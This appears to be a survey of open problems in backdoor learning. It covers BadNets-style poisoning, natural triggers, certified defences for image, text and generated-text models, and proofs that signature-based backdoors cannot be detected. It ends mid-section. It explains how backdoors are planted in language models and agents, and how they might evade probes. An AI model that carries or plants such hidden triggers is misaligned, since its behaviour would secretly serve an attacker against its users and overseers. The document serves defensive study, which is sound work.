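# Open problems in backdoor learning: certified guarantees, natural triggers, and backdoors in language and multimodal models

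## What a backdoor is and which questions are unsettled

In machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that produces behaviour chosen by an attacker when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Some authors call it a "trojan". The model handles all other inputs normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary data sees nothing unusual. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so inspecting the code will not reveal it.

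Research on backdoors began in 2017 with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It has since moved on to language models and to models that process pictures and text together. Three questions remain unsettled: whether a defence can be proved to work, what to do about triggers that are ordinary objects or that nobody planted, and how far findings from image classifiers hold for the newer models.

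### The stop-sign classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what became the standard example of a backdoor. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Its training set had 8,612 American images. They copied training pictures, pasted a trigger image about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed limits and trained the network on the originals and altered copies together. They did this once for each of three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

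The three networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer who checked only the average would have had no reason to reject the flower version. The bomb version's accuracy fell more on speed-limit signs than on average, from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work on a physical sign, but not how reliably.

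A backdoored network acts like two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that lets the detector's output override the classifier's. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the architecture, but training on poisoned samples (examples that the attacker has added or altered) finds weights that do both jobs. In one of the sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. After they retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered the network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

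### How researchers measure a backdoor

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the three usual measures. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a test input with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger, and $t$ for the attacker's target:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t]$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

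$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{number of poisoned samples}}{\text{number of training samples}}$$

Each of these measures needs qualification in practice. A success rate depends on which inputs are counted, and the figures above cover only stop signs. Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide damage to a single class, as it did with the bomb. Gu and colleagues state no poisoning rate alongside the traffic-sign results, though in their test on handwritten digits the attack succeeded with 10% of the training set poisoned. The same poisoning rate can also represent very different amounts of data. One per cent of a small image collection is a few hundred pictures, while one per cent of a language model's training data is an enormous amount of text. Experiments on language models have made the absolute number of poisoned documents a separate question.

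The other two measures, success rate and clean accuracy, are also hard to apply to text, because a chatbot's reply doesn't fall into one of a fixed set of classes. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) therefore define success by a test on the output, such as whether the reply contains an insult, and replace clean accuracy with whatever measures suit the task. Mistakes by the person or program applying the test can then distort the success rate. Fendley, Staley and colleagues also found that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to spot and for poison that makes up a small share of the data, so a "stealthy" attack can mean different things in different papers.

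### Ways in, and places to stand

Altering data requires the least control over training. The attacker contributes samples to a model that somebody else trains and hopes the model learns the rule. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned samples have false labels, like the stop signs above. A clean-label attack alters only the content of the samples, and every label is correct. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, but they suit the common case in which an outsider can submit files but can't control how others label them.

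An attacker who controls the training run can do much more, such as change the training objective, the source code or the random numbers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, tampering with the random numbers alone can give certain simple models a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Attackers can also edit the weights of a finished model and pass it on, or send poisoned updates to a model that many parties train jointly. Abbasi and colleagues also list attacks that flip single bits in a computer's memory once the model is in use.

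The value of a defence depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. A guarantee that holds against fifty poisoned samples does not cover an attacker who rewrote the weights. NIST calls robustness against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem, partly because training is random by design, which makes it hard to apply the program checks that work for ordinary software.

Defenders' access varies just as much. A defender with the training data can look for outlying samples and remove them, or change the training procedure. One with only the finished model can examine its weights or use trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that pushes many different inputs into one class. One who runs the model can also check inputs as they arrive. STRIP, an early run-time method, superimposes other images on each incoming image and checks how much the predictions vary.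 Predictions that barely change suggest that a trigger is determining the output regardless of the rest of the image.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences start from a trained model, 33% act during training, and very few clean the data beforehand. Starting from a trained model is practical because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency that concentrated on finished models for this reason. Abad and colleagues consider a trained model the worst place to start, because the attack has already succeeded by then.

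Someone with white-box access to a model can see its weights and inner workings, while someone with black-box access can see only its inputs and outputs. NIST uses these terms to describe the attacker's access, and Goldwasser and colleagues use them to describe the access of the person testing the model. The second usage is the one that matters for whether a backdoor can stay hidden.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

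A defender may want to find out whether a backdoor exists (detection), identify what triggers it (reconstruction), eliminate its effect (removal), or prove that a prediction is safe (certification). Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Defenders can detect a backdoor as it activates without reconstructing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes work with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In models with a deliberately planted backdoor, the probes detected when the model was about to misbehave, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. The examples used to build some of these probes contained no hint of the trigger. But such a probe cannot flag a backdoored model before the trigger appears, and an attacker who knows about the probe might train the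 model to evade it.

Papers on attacks often call a trigger stealthy because it evaded particular detectors. This can be mistaken for evidence that the trigger is computationally impossible to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the two properties and finds no computational barrier to reconstructing several kinds of stealthy text trigger once the defender has comparable observations to learn from.

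Defenders can try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that weakened backdoors in language models without knowledge of the trigger. However, Reese and colleagues explain that removal always reduces clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean to begin with, and that nobody can be sure afterwards that the whole backdoor is gone. Detection leaves the model intact but can always miss a backdoor.

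Certification addresses a narrower question than any of these. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as a given number of poisoned samples, can change a particular prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. A certificate does not show whether an attack occurred, but the certified prediction is the same either way if the attacker stayed within the budget.

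### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't tamper with training but searches a normally trained model for an existing weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker puts the weakness in. A backdoor attacker can therefore choose the trigger more freely. Gu and colleagues could use a plain yellow square, while stickers that fool a normally trained sign classifier need patterns computed for that purpose.

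The distinction between a planted backdoor and other weaknesses is clear in principle but can be very hard to see in a finished model, because it concerns how the weakness got there and the tester can observe only the model's behaviour. In the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoored input is a slightly changed input with a different output, which also describes an adversarial example. Reese and colleagues encountered this problem throughout their programme. When a detector found a patch that caused strong misclassification, the cause might be a planted trigger, an adversarial example or a badly trained network, and such false alarms were a major problem. The programme's testers had to make their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could so that a planted trigger would stand out. A defender cannot assume that a model downloaded from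 the internet was prepared this way.

### Two meanings of "natural"

In one usage, "natural" describes what the attacker picks as a trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) start from physical triggers, which are real objects, such as sunglasses, that are in the scene when someone takes the picture. Photographing thousands of such scenes is laborious, so they looked for objects that already appear together in public image collections. If enough pictures show a table with a pencil on it, an attacker can make the pencil a trigger by relabeling those pictures "chair", without editing any pixels. This still requires an attacker to tamper with the labels. "Natural trigger" is the clearer name for this, although Wenger and colleagues call it a natural backdoor.

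The other usage removes the attacker from training altogether. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give the name natural backdoor to a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted. In one honestly trained model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Their definition asks for a model $f$ and a fixed transformation $g$ such that:

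- $f$ is accurate on clean inputs;
- $f(g(x))$ is the attacker's target for most inputs $x$ of the class under attack;
- a person would still put $g(x)$ in the same class as $x$.

The definition does not depend on where $g$ came from. A sceptic could object that this is only a universal adversarial perturbation, an already known kind of adversarial example that works on many inputs at once. Tao and colleagues reply that those perturbations must be imperceptible and aim at no particular class, while a natural backdoor may be plainly visible and has a target class. The reply is fair, but the boundary is partly conventional. Nobody can compute what a person would see, so Tao and colleagues replace the third condition with a limit on a measured distance, such as the number of changed pixels. How many natural backdoors a model has then depends on the distance and the limit.

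*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) connects the two usages by showing that a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of the training data. A model that has learned to expect grass under cows has learned a rule of much the same form as the sticker rule. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and their detection method has guarantees as long as that is true.

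### The open questions

One open question about certified guarantees is how large an attack a certificate can cover, and through which of the attacker's routes, before the defended model becomes too inaccurate or too computationally demanding to use. Another is where guarantees are provably impossible, and whether those impossibility results apply to the models people train in practice.

Many defences search for something out of place, but a natural trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a pencil on a table. It is unclear which defences work against such triggers. If an honestly trained model also has weaknesses that behave like backdoors, can any test of the finished model distinguish them from planted ones, or should defenders repair both regardless of origin?

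It is unsettled which results from image models also hold for language models, and some may not. A search for a trigger in an image can use gradients, which show how to adjust the image in small continuous steps, but words do not vary continuously. Language models are also trained in several stages, and an attacker might gain access to any of them. There is also much less evidence on text than on images. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. The first image round of Reese and colleagues' programme had 1,200 models, while its round on pretrained language models had 24.

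Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each supports different conclusions. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but none outside them. An experiment with a planted backdoor shows that an attack can work on a given model with a given degree of access, but not how often anyone tries it. A trial of a defence measures its success rate against the attacks tested, and Abad and colleagues report that such trials almost never include an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Only observation of public datasets, released models and reported cases can show what happens outside laboratories, and it is limited to what somebody has noticed, since a backdoored model whose trigger has never come up looks from outside like a model without a backdoor.

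## Guarantees proved for training on poisoned data

A defender who controls training can limit how much any one training sample influences a prediction. If the limit is strict enough, a small number of poisoned samples cannot change the prediction, whatever they contain, and the defender can prove this without finding them. The methods below all work this way, but differ in how they limit the influence and how they measure the amount of poisoning the attacker is allowed.

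### Voting over partitions

Levine and Feizi proposed the simplest method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021). The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every test input. A fixed hash function assigns each sample to a part based only on that sample's content, so adding or removing one sample does not move the others. The change therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote on each input.

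Write $V_1$ for the votes of the winning class and $V_2$ for those of the runner-up. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the rule as follows: the prediction survives any $k$ changes to the training set if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

The factor of two is there because a changed vote takes one from the winner and can add one to the runner-up. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one class and 20 for the runner-up. If 25 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, the score is 45 to 45, so the prediction survives 25 poisoned samples if ties go to the original winner and 24 if they go against it. The formula gives 24 to allow for the second case. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) points out that a replaced sample can count twice, because the hash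 may send the new version to a different part. The same vote then guarantees the prediction against only 12 replacements.

The defender can learn something about clean training by counting votes from models trained on the poisoned data, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If every dataset within 24 changes of the poisoned one gives the same winner, and the clean dataset is within 24 changes, then clean training gives that winner too.

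The models vote on the input as it arrives, including any trigger. For a stop sign with a yellow square on it, a certificate guarantees the label that clean training would have given the same picture. This is normally what the user wants, because a network trained on clean data usually ignores the square. But the certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct, or that the sign would have received the same label without the square. If clean training produces a film-review classifier that the word "tomatoes" can flip, the flipped verdict can still be certified. High certified accuracy on clean test images also does not show how often triggered images will get a certificate, because the vote on them may be much closer.

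Partition voting trains each model on only a small share of the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, so splitting it into a hundred parts leaves each model with 600. Using more parts raises the maximum number of poisoned examples the guarantee can cover, which is about half the number of models, but makes each model less accurate. Training must also be reproducible, because if it used fresh random numbers, a model's vote could change even when its data had not.

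### Noise and random bags

Randomized smoothing uses random noise instead of a fixed partition. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains many models, adding fresh Gaussian noise to the training images and the test image for each one, and takes the majority vote. With enough noise, a clean training set and a slightly altered one become hard to tell apart, so the average prediction cannot differ much between them.

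The budget in RAB is the total size of all the changes, measured as a Euclidean distance over the whole training set. If the attacker changes $m$ images by a distance $\varepsilon$ each, the total is $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. The standard certificate for Gaussian noise then covers any total below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the vote share against a single rival, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing 300 images by a distance of 1 each gives a total of 17.3, but noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 99.9% cover only about 1.5. At the same vote share, the defender would have to raise the noise to about 5.6. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the digits unrecognisable.

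Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) leave the images alone and randomise which ones each model sees. This is bagging: each model trains on a "bag" of $k$ samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the $n$ available. If $m$ of the $n$ are poisoned, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

The proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every such bag. A prediction with vote shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the top two classes is therefore certified when $p_1 - p_2 > 2q$. With 60,000 samples, 300 of them poisoned, and bags of 100, $q$ is 0.39 and the top class must lead by more than 79 percentage points. Bags of 30 reduce $q$ to 0.14, but 30 images are very few for learning to classify ten digits. With bags of 139 or more samples, $q$ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

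*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines the two kinds of randomness by drawing bags and then randomly changing some feature values and labels. Its budget limits how many features the attacker may alter in each sample. The budget also allows altered features in the test input, so the certificate can cover a trigger of a few pixels. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip treats the label as one more feature with the same set of possible values, so it cannot certify against false labels when the images are black and white and there are ten classes. They also note that its preparatory computation grows with the cube of the number of features.

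### Certifying the poison and the trigger together

Certificates for poisoned training data alone, or for an altered test input alone, have existed for years. Combining the two tightly is difficult. BagFlip and RAB each do so for one kind of noise, and two frameworks from 2026 are more general.

Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, start from a technique for protecting personal data. A randomised algorithm $M$ is differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $X$ and $X'$ and any set $B$ of possible outcomes,

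$$\Pr[M(X) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in B] + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that measure how much information leaks, and $\varepsilon$ is not the size of a change to an image. If one person's record barely affects the algorithm's output, an observer cannot learn much about that person, and one poisoned record cannot do much damage.

The usual way to train a network with this property is called DP-SGD. At each step it draws a random batch, caps the influence of each example on the update, and adds Gaussian noise. Most earlier robustness proofs summarised the resulting privacy coarsely, for instance by a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. Saxena and colleagues keep the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. A computer can combine the profile of the training step with the profile of noise added to the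 test input, and the prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) > 1.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ in both terms gives $p_1 - p_2 > 2\delta(0)$, which has the same form as the bagging rule. Other values of $\varepsilon$ can certify predictions that $\varepsilon = 0$ does not. An attacker who adds or removes up to $R$ samples can mix additions and removals in different proportions. Saxena and colleagues check the $R+1$ mixtures separately and use the weakest result. This is slower than using one bound for all the mixtures, but it gives a larger guarantee.

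They also extend partition voting to cover a trigger. With $N$ parts, $R$ poisoned samples and a profile $\delta_b$ for the test-time noise, the combined profile for $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

A model picked at random from the $N$ models was trained on poisoned data with probability $R/N$, and in that case the proof assumes nothing about its output. Otherwise, only the change to the test input matters. With 100 parts, 10 poisoned samples, test-time noise of 0.5 and a trigger of size 0.25, $\delta_b(0)$ is about 0.20 and the total is 0.28, so a lead of 56 percentage points is enough.

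In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues obtained stronger certificates with DP-SGD than earlier privacy-based analyses had. They also found that one of those analyses, by Liu and colleagues (2023), failed to account for sensitivity growing with the number of poisoned samples, so they derived a corrected version for a fair comparison. Such a mistake is hard to notice in experiments, because a certificate that overstates robustness looks the same as a valid, stronger one.

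Rose and Oprea randomise the data instead of the learning algorithm. They draw a bag, add noise to the images and, if needed, the labels, and add noise to the test input. Their attacker can replace samples but cannot add or delete any. The attacker's budget specifies how many samples can be poisoned, how much each image can change, whether labels can change, and how large the trigger can be at test time. The proof bounds how far the attacker can shift the distribution of the noisy data, using a family of distance measures called f-divergences. Total variation, the simplest of them, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

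### A certificate worked through

Take the same 60,000 images, with 300 poisoned and bags of 100. Each poisoned image differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_f = 1$, and the noise is $\sigma = 0.5$. The number $s$ of poisoned images in a bag follows a binomial distribution. Given $s$, the clean and poisoned versions of the bag are at most $\varepsilon_f\sqrt{s}$ apart. Two Gaussian distributions whose centres are $r$ standard deviations apart have a total variation of $2\Phi(r/2) - 1$. If the attacker also adds a trigger of size $\varepsilon_{te}$ to the test image, the squared distances add up, and the bound is

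$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-s}\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

| Poisoned images in the bag | Probability | Total variation, no trigger | Total variation, trigger of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.606 | 0 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.683 | 0.843 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.843 | 0.917 |
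| 3 | 0.012 | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| 4 or more | 0.002 | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.28** | **0.75** |

The lead must again exceed twice the bound, which without a trigger is 57 percentage points, compared with 79 for bagging alone. The improvement comes from the bags with one or two poisoned images. The bound for bagging alone counts these bags as lost, whereas the noise hides part of the change. The benefit disappears quickly as the changes get larger. At $\varepsilon_f = 2$, the bound without a trigger is already 0.38, compared with 0.39 for bagging alone, and Rose and Oprea's measurements on MNIST show the same convergence.

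With the trigger, the required lead is 151 percentage points, which is impossible. Most of this comes from the trigger, since the total variation bound would be 0.68 even with no poisoned images. Total variation is too crude here, because the Gaussian rule used for RAB requires a vote share of only 97.7% to cover a trigger of size 1 on its own. Rose and Oprea therefore rely mainly on hockey-stick divergences, the same quantities that make up a privacy profile. In this example, these divergences give a guarantee against the 300 poisoned images and the trigger together once the winning class has about 99% of the votes.

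### Certified accuracy and its cost

Rose and Oprea tested backdoor certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of each. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of up to 1 on MNIST or 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but could not change labels. On MNIST 1s versus 7s, with 13,007 training images, their method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% when 2% of the training set was poisoned, while RAB's was zero beyond 0.5%. At the lowest poisoned fraction in the comparison, RAB's certified accuracy was 95.9% on this task, 74.1% on full MNIST, 63.5% on two-class CIFAR-10 and 18.4% on full CIFAR-10, and it fell to zero at the higher fractions. Rose and Oprea's method tolerates more poisoning because each of its models trains on a bag containing only a few of the poisoned images, while each RAB model trains on all of them.

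The 45% certified accuracy at 2% poisoning is a large advance over RAB, but it is too low for a usable digit classifier. A program that ignored the training data and always answered "1" would be right on about half of the test images, and poisoning could not change its answers. Certified accuracy on a two-class task is therefore useful only above about 50%.

When the attacker could also change labels but not the test image, adding heavy noise to both images and labels extended the certificates on the 1-or-7 task to 3.5% of the training set. Label noise helped only on the two-class tasks. Noise does more damage to labels than to images, because an image keeps much of its information when each pixel changes slightly, while a sample has only one label.

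These certificates took 10,000 models for each digit task and 1,000 for each photograph task. More models allow a tighter estimate of the true vote shares, which the defender can only estimate from a finite number of votes. Rose and Oprea allow a 0.1% chance of error over the whole test set. On a ten-class task with 10,000 test images, 1,000 unanimous votes therefore show only that the true share is at least about 98%, while 10,000 show that it is at least 99.8%. The worked example with a trigger needs 99%, so 1,000 models could not certify it even if they all agreed.

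The digit models are tiny networks. In the ten-digit backdoor test, each trained on a bag of 300 images, so one pass over all the bags meant processing three million images, fifty times the size of the training set. That much computation is practical for digit models but would be far less practical for a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Partition voting takes less computation because its parts do not overlap, and its certificates are exact, with no allowance for sampling error.

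### Attacks outside the budget

A distance of 1 on an MNIST image is one pixel turned from black to white, or a much fainter change spread over all the pixels. A white square of three pixels by three on a black background is at a distance of 3. Physical triggers are much further out of range. If an object covers 5% of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and changes each colour value there by half its range, the distance is about 43. Even this calculation overstates how well the method applies, because it assumes an original picture to measure from, and none exists when someone puts on sunglasses before the picture is taken.

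Partition voting and plain bagging work better here because their guarantees limit the number of poisoned samples but not how much each one changes. A mislabeled photograph of a person in sunglasses therefore counts as one poisoned sample. However, the certificate guarantees only that a new photograph gets the label that clean training would have given it, so it offers no protection if sunglasses already change the predictions of models trained on clean data.

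A dishonest trainer is a harder problem, because all these proofs assume that the trainer splits or randomises the data in a set way, trains as prescribed and counts the votes. A buyer cannot tell from the finished weights whether the supplier did this. The buyer therefore needs a different kind of guarantee, such as a proof that some treatment removes a backdoor without first detecting it.

The same gap exists when an honest defender starts from somebody else's model. Saxena and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so their certificates cover changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 data used afterwards but not poisoning of ImageNet.

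### Certificates for text classifiers

Gaussian noise cannot be applied directly to text because words do not vary continuously. Voting can be used on text, but Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *TextGuard* that partition voting and bagging tolerate poisoning in less than 1% of the texts. They instead divide up the words so that every model sees a piece of every text.

A hash assigns each word in the vocabulary to one of $m$ groups, so a given word falls in the same group in every text. Each model trains on the words of its own group from all the texts, in a fixed order unrelated to their order in the sentence, and the models vote. A trigger made of $e$ different words can then affect at most $e$ groups. If the attacker leaves the labels correct, the models for the remaining groups train on exactly what they would have seen without the attack. With nine models, a seven-to-two vote would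 therefore survive any two-word trigger, however many texts contained it. False labels complicate the argument because each text's label goes to every group.

Pei and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than that of partition voting. The trigger words in a test input also reach only their own groups, so the certified label is the one the text would have had without the trigger. Rearranging the sentence does not change the result, because the models never receive the original word order. They therefore also lose any meaning that depended on that order. In one of the paper's examples, a model receives little more than "a a shapeless soggy" from a film review. The guarantee covers only triggers made from a small set of words, so it does not cover a trigger that is a writing style.

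Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard against an actual attack with correctly labelled poisoned examples on a standard set of film reviews. The attack succeeded 17.54% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against every defence without proofs that they tested. They had added two techniques to improve TextGuard's performance in such tests, so the 17.54% does not reflect the certified method alone. Their guarantee requires the defender to have full control over training, and they leave attacks on the model itself to future work.

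He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, address the case that TextGuard leaves out, in which an attacker poisons a language model during its initial training. The defender downloads the model and adapts it to a classification task without seeing the poisoned data. During this adaptation, the defender adds noise to the layers nearest the output, then makes several noisy copies of the adapted model. When a text arrives, the system searches for the passages that most affect the model's output and randomly inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps words there more often than elsewhere. The copies then vote on how to classify the text, based on these altered versions.

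The certificate is meant to cover any trigger that changes up to a stated share of the words, and to guarantee the label that a clean model would have given the clean text. But the model's weights came from the attacker, and noise in the upper layers does not by itself limit what the attacker stored in the lower ones. In their proof, He and colleagues start by assuming that smoothing the weights is effective. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which a defender has no obvious way to check on a downloaded model. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) also uses smoothing to certify language models against backdoors.

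### Certificates for generated text

A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than a single label that could be certified. Each token has around 50,000 possibilities and influences the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker divide the problem into two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker cannot change the output at all, while validity means that the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output, though harmless changes of wording are allowed.

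Both use partition voting, with models that vote on the next token. Suppose 100 models give 30, 28, 27 and 15 votes to four harmless tokens and none to a harmful one. Two poisoned examples are enough to put the second token in first place, so the output has almost no stability. Making the harmful token win takes 22 poisoned examples, because the attacker has to take votes from all three leaders until they have 21 each and the harmful token has 22. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm computes this minimum for any set of votes.

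In a longer output, a certificate for the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker offer two methods. One certifies each position in turn and takes the smallest result. The other has the models vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but the vote splits when models word the same answer differently.

Their most impressive result concerns an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small language model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the set, to cause a different valid call. The ensemble called the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. A certified call can still be wrong, because the certificate doesn't cover accuracy. On one graphics processor, the ensemble took 150 seconds to answer,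 compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Open-ended conversation gave much weaker results. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three small models on human preferences between pairs of answers. With plain voting and one poisoned example, the first token was guaranteed to stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, and the certified stretch of text averaged about six tokens. With nine poisoned examples, these figures fell to 10% to 46% of prompts and half a token or less. A run-off procedure raised the share of prompts with a guaranteed first token to between 42% and 62% for nine poisoned examples.

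Validity guarantees covered more tokens, 20 to 25 against one poisoned example and 8 or 9 against nine. However, they rule out only a specified harmful text, so the model could still give the same advice in other words. Ghitu and Wicker also certify prompts in batches of 100, which spreads the attacker's budget over the whole batch and extends the guarantee to at least 21 tokens against nine poisoned examples. This guarantee covers how many of the prompts stay safe, but not which ones.

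Both experiments started from pretrained models, and the certificates cover only the examples used in later training. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. A prompt containing a trigger can still receive a certificate, but as with images, the certificate guarantees only the output that clean training would have produced for that prompt.

They also tested the 20-model ensembles against a real attack that trains a model to mention a chosen subject, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against the ensemble. The proof does not explain this drop, because a guarantee from 20 votes can never cover more than nine poisoned examples, and with a tenth of the data poisoned, practically every model had trained on some poisoned examples. The ensemble may resist other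 attacks just as well, but this would have to be tested.

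## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Certificates protect a defender who runs the training, but a customer who buys a finished model can only examine what the supplier delivers. For some kinds of model, there are proofs that this examination will not detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate when the bank tests it on past applications. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the program approves it, and the firm sells this service to applicants.

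### Detection as a game

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing two training procedures. The honest one returns a model $h$. The attacker's returns a model $\tilde h$ and a key, and with the key the attacker can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. A tester $A$ receives a model from one of the two procedures and must say which one produced it. The tester's advantage is

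$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = \text{“backdoored”}] - \Pr[A(h) = \text{“backdoored”}]\bigr|.$$

A perfect tester has an advantage of 1. A tester that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every efficient tester shrinks towards zero as the models grow. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Cryptographers usually also require the advantage to shrink faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the advantage shrinks towards zero even for testers with unlimited computing time. The best advantage such a tester can achieve is the total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored models, which also appears in the certificates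 for poisoned data.

The tester in this game may know how the attacker works, lacking only the key and the attacker's random choices. The proof therefore covers testers who adapt to the attack, which experiments usually leave out. It also implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. What the proof establishes depends on which models count as honest, and later authors have chosen very different ones.

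### Any model, tested from outside

The broadest result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every kind of model. It assumes that the attacker controls the whole delivered model and that the tester has only black-box access. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of the rest. If it isn't, the model returns exactly what the original would have returned.

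A tester who sends queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so a successful test for the backdoor would also break the signature scheme. Most of the proofs below have this form, which cryptographers call a reduction. This one relies on the very mild assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Someone who can read the weights may well notice the signature checker, but no efficient method will find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original, so trigger inversion fails too. Seeing the backdoor in use does not help either. An auditor at the bank who had caught a hundred doctored applications still could not produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

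### Random features, tested from inside

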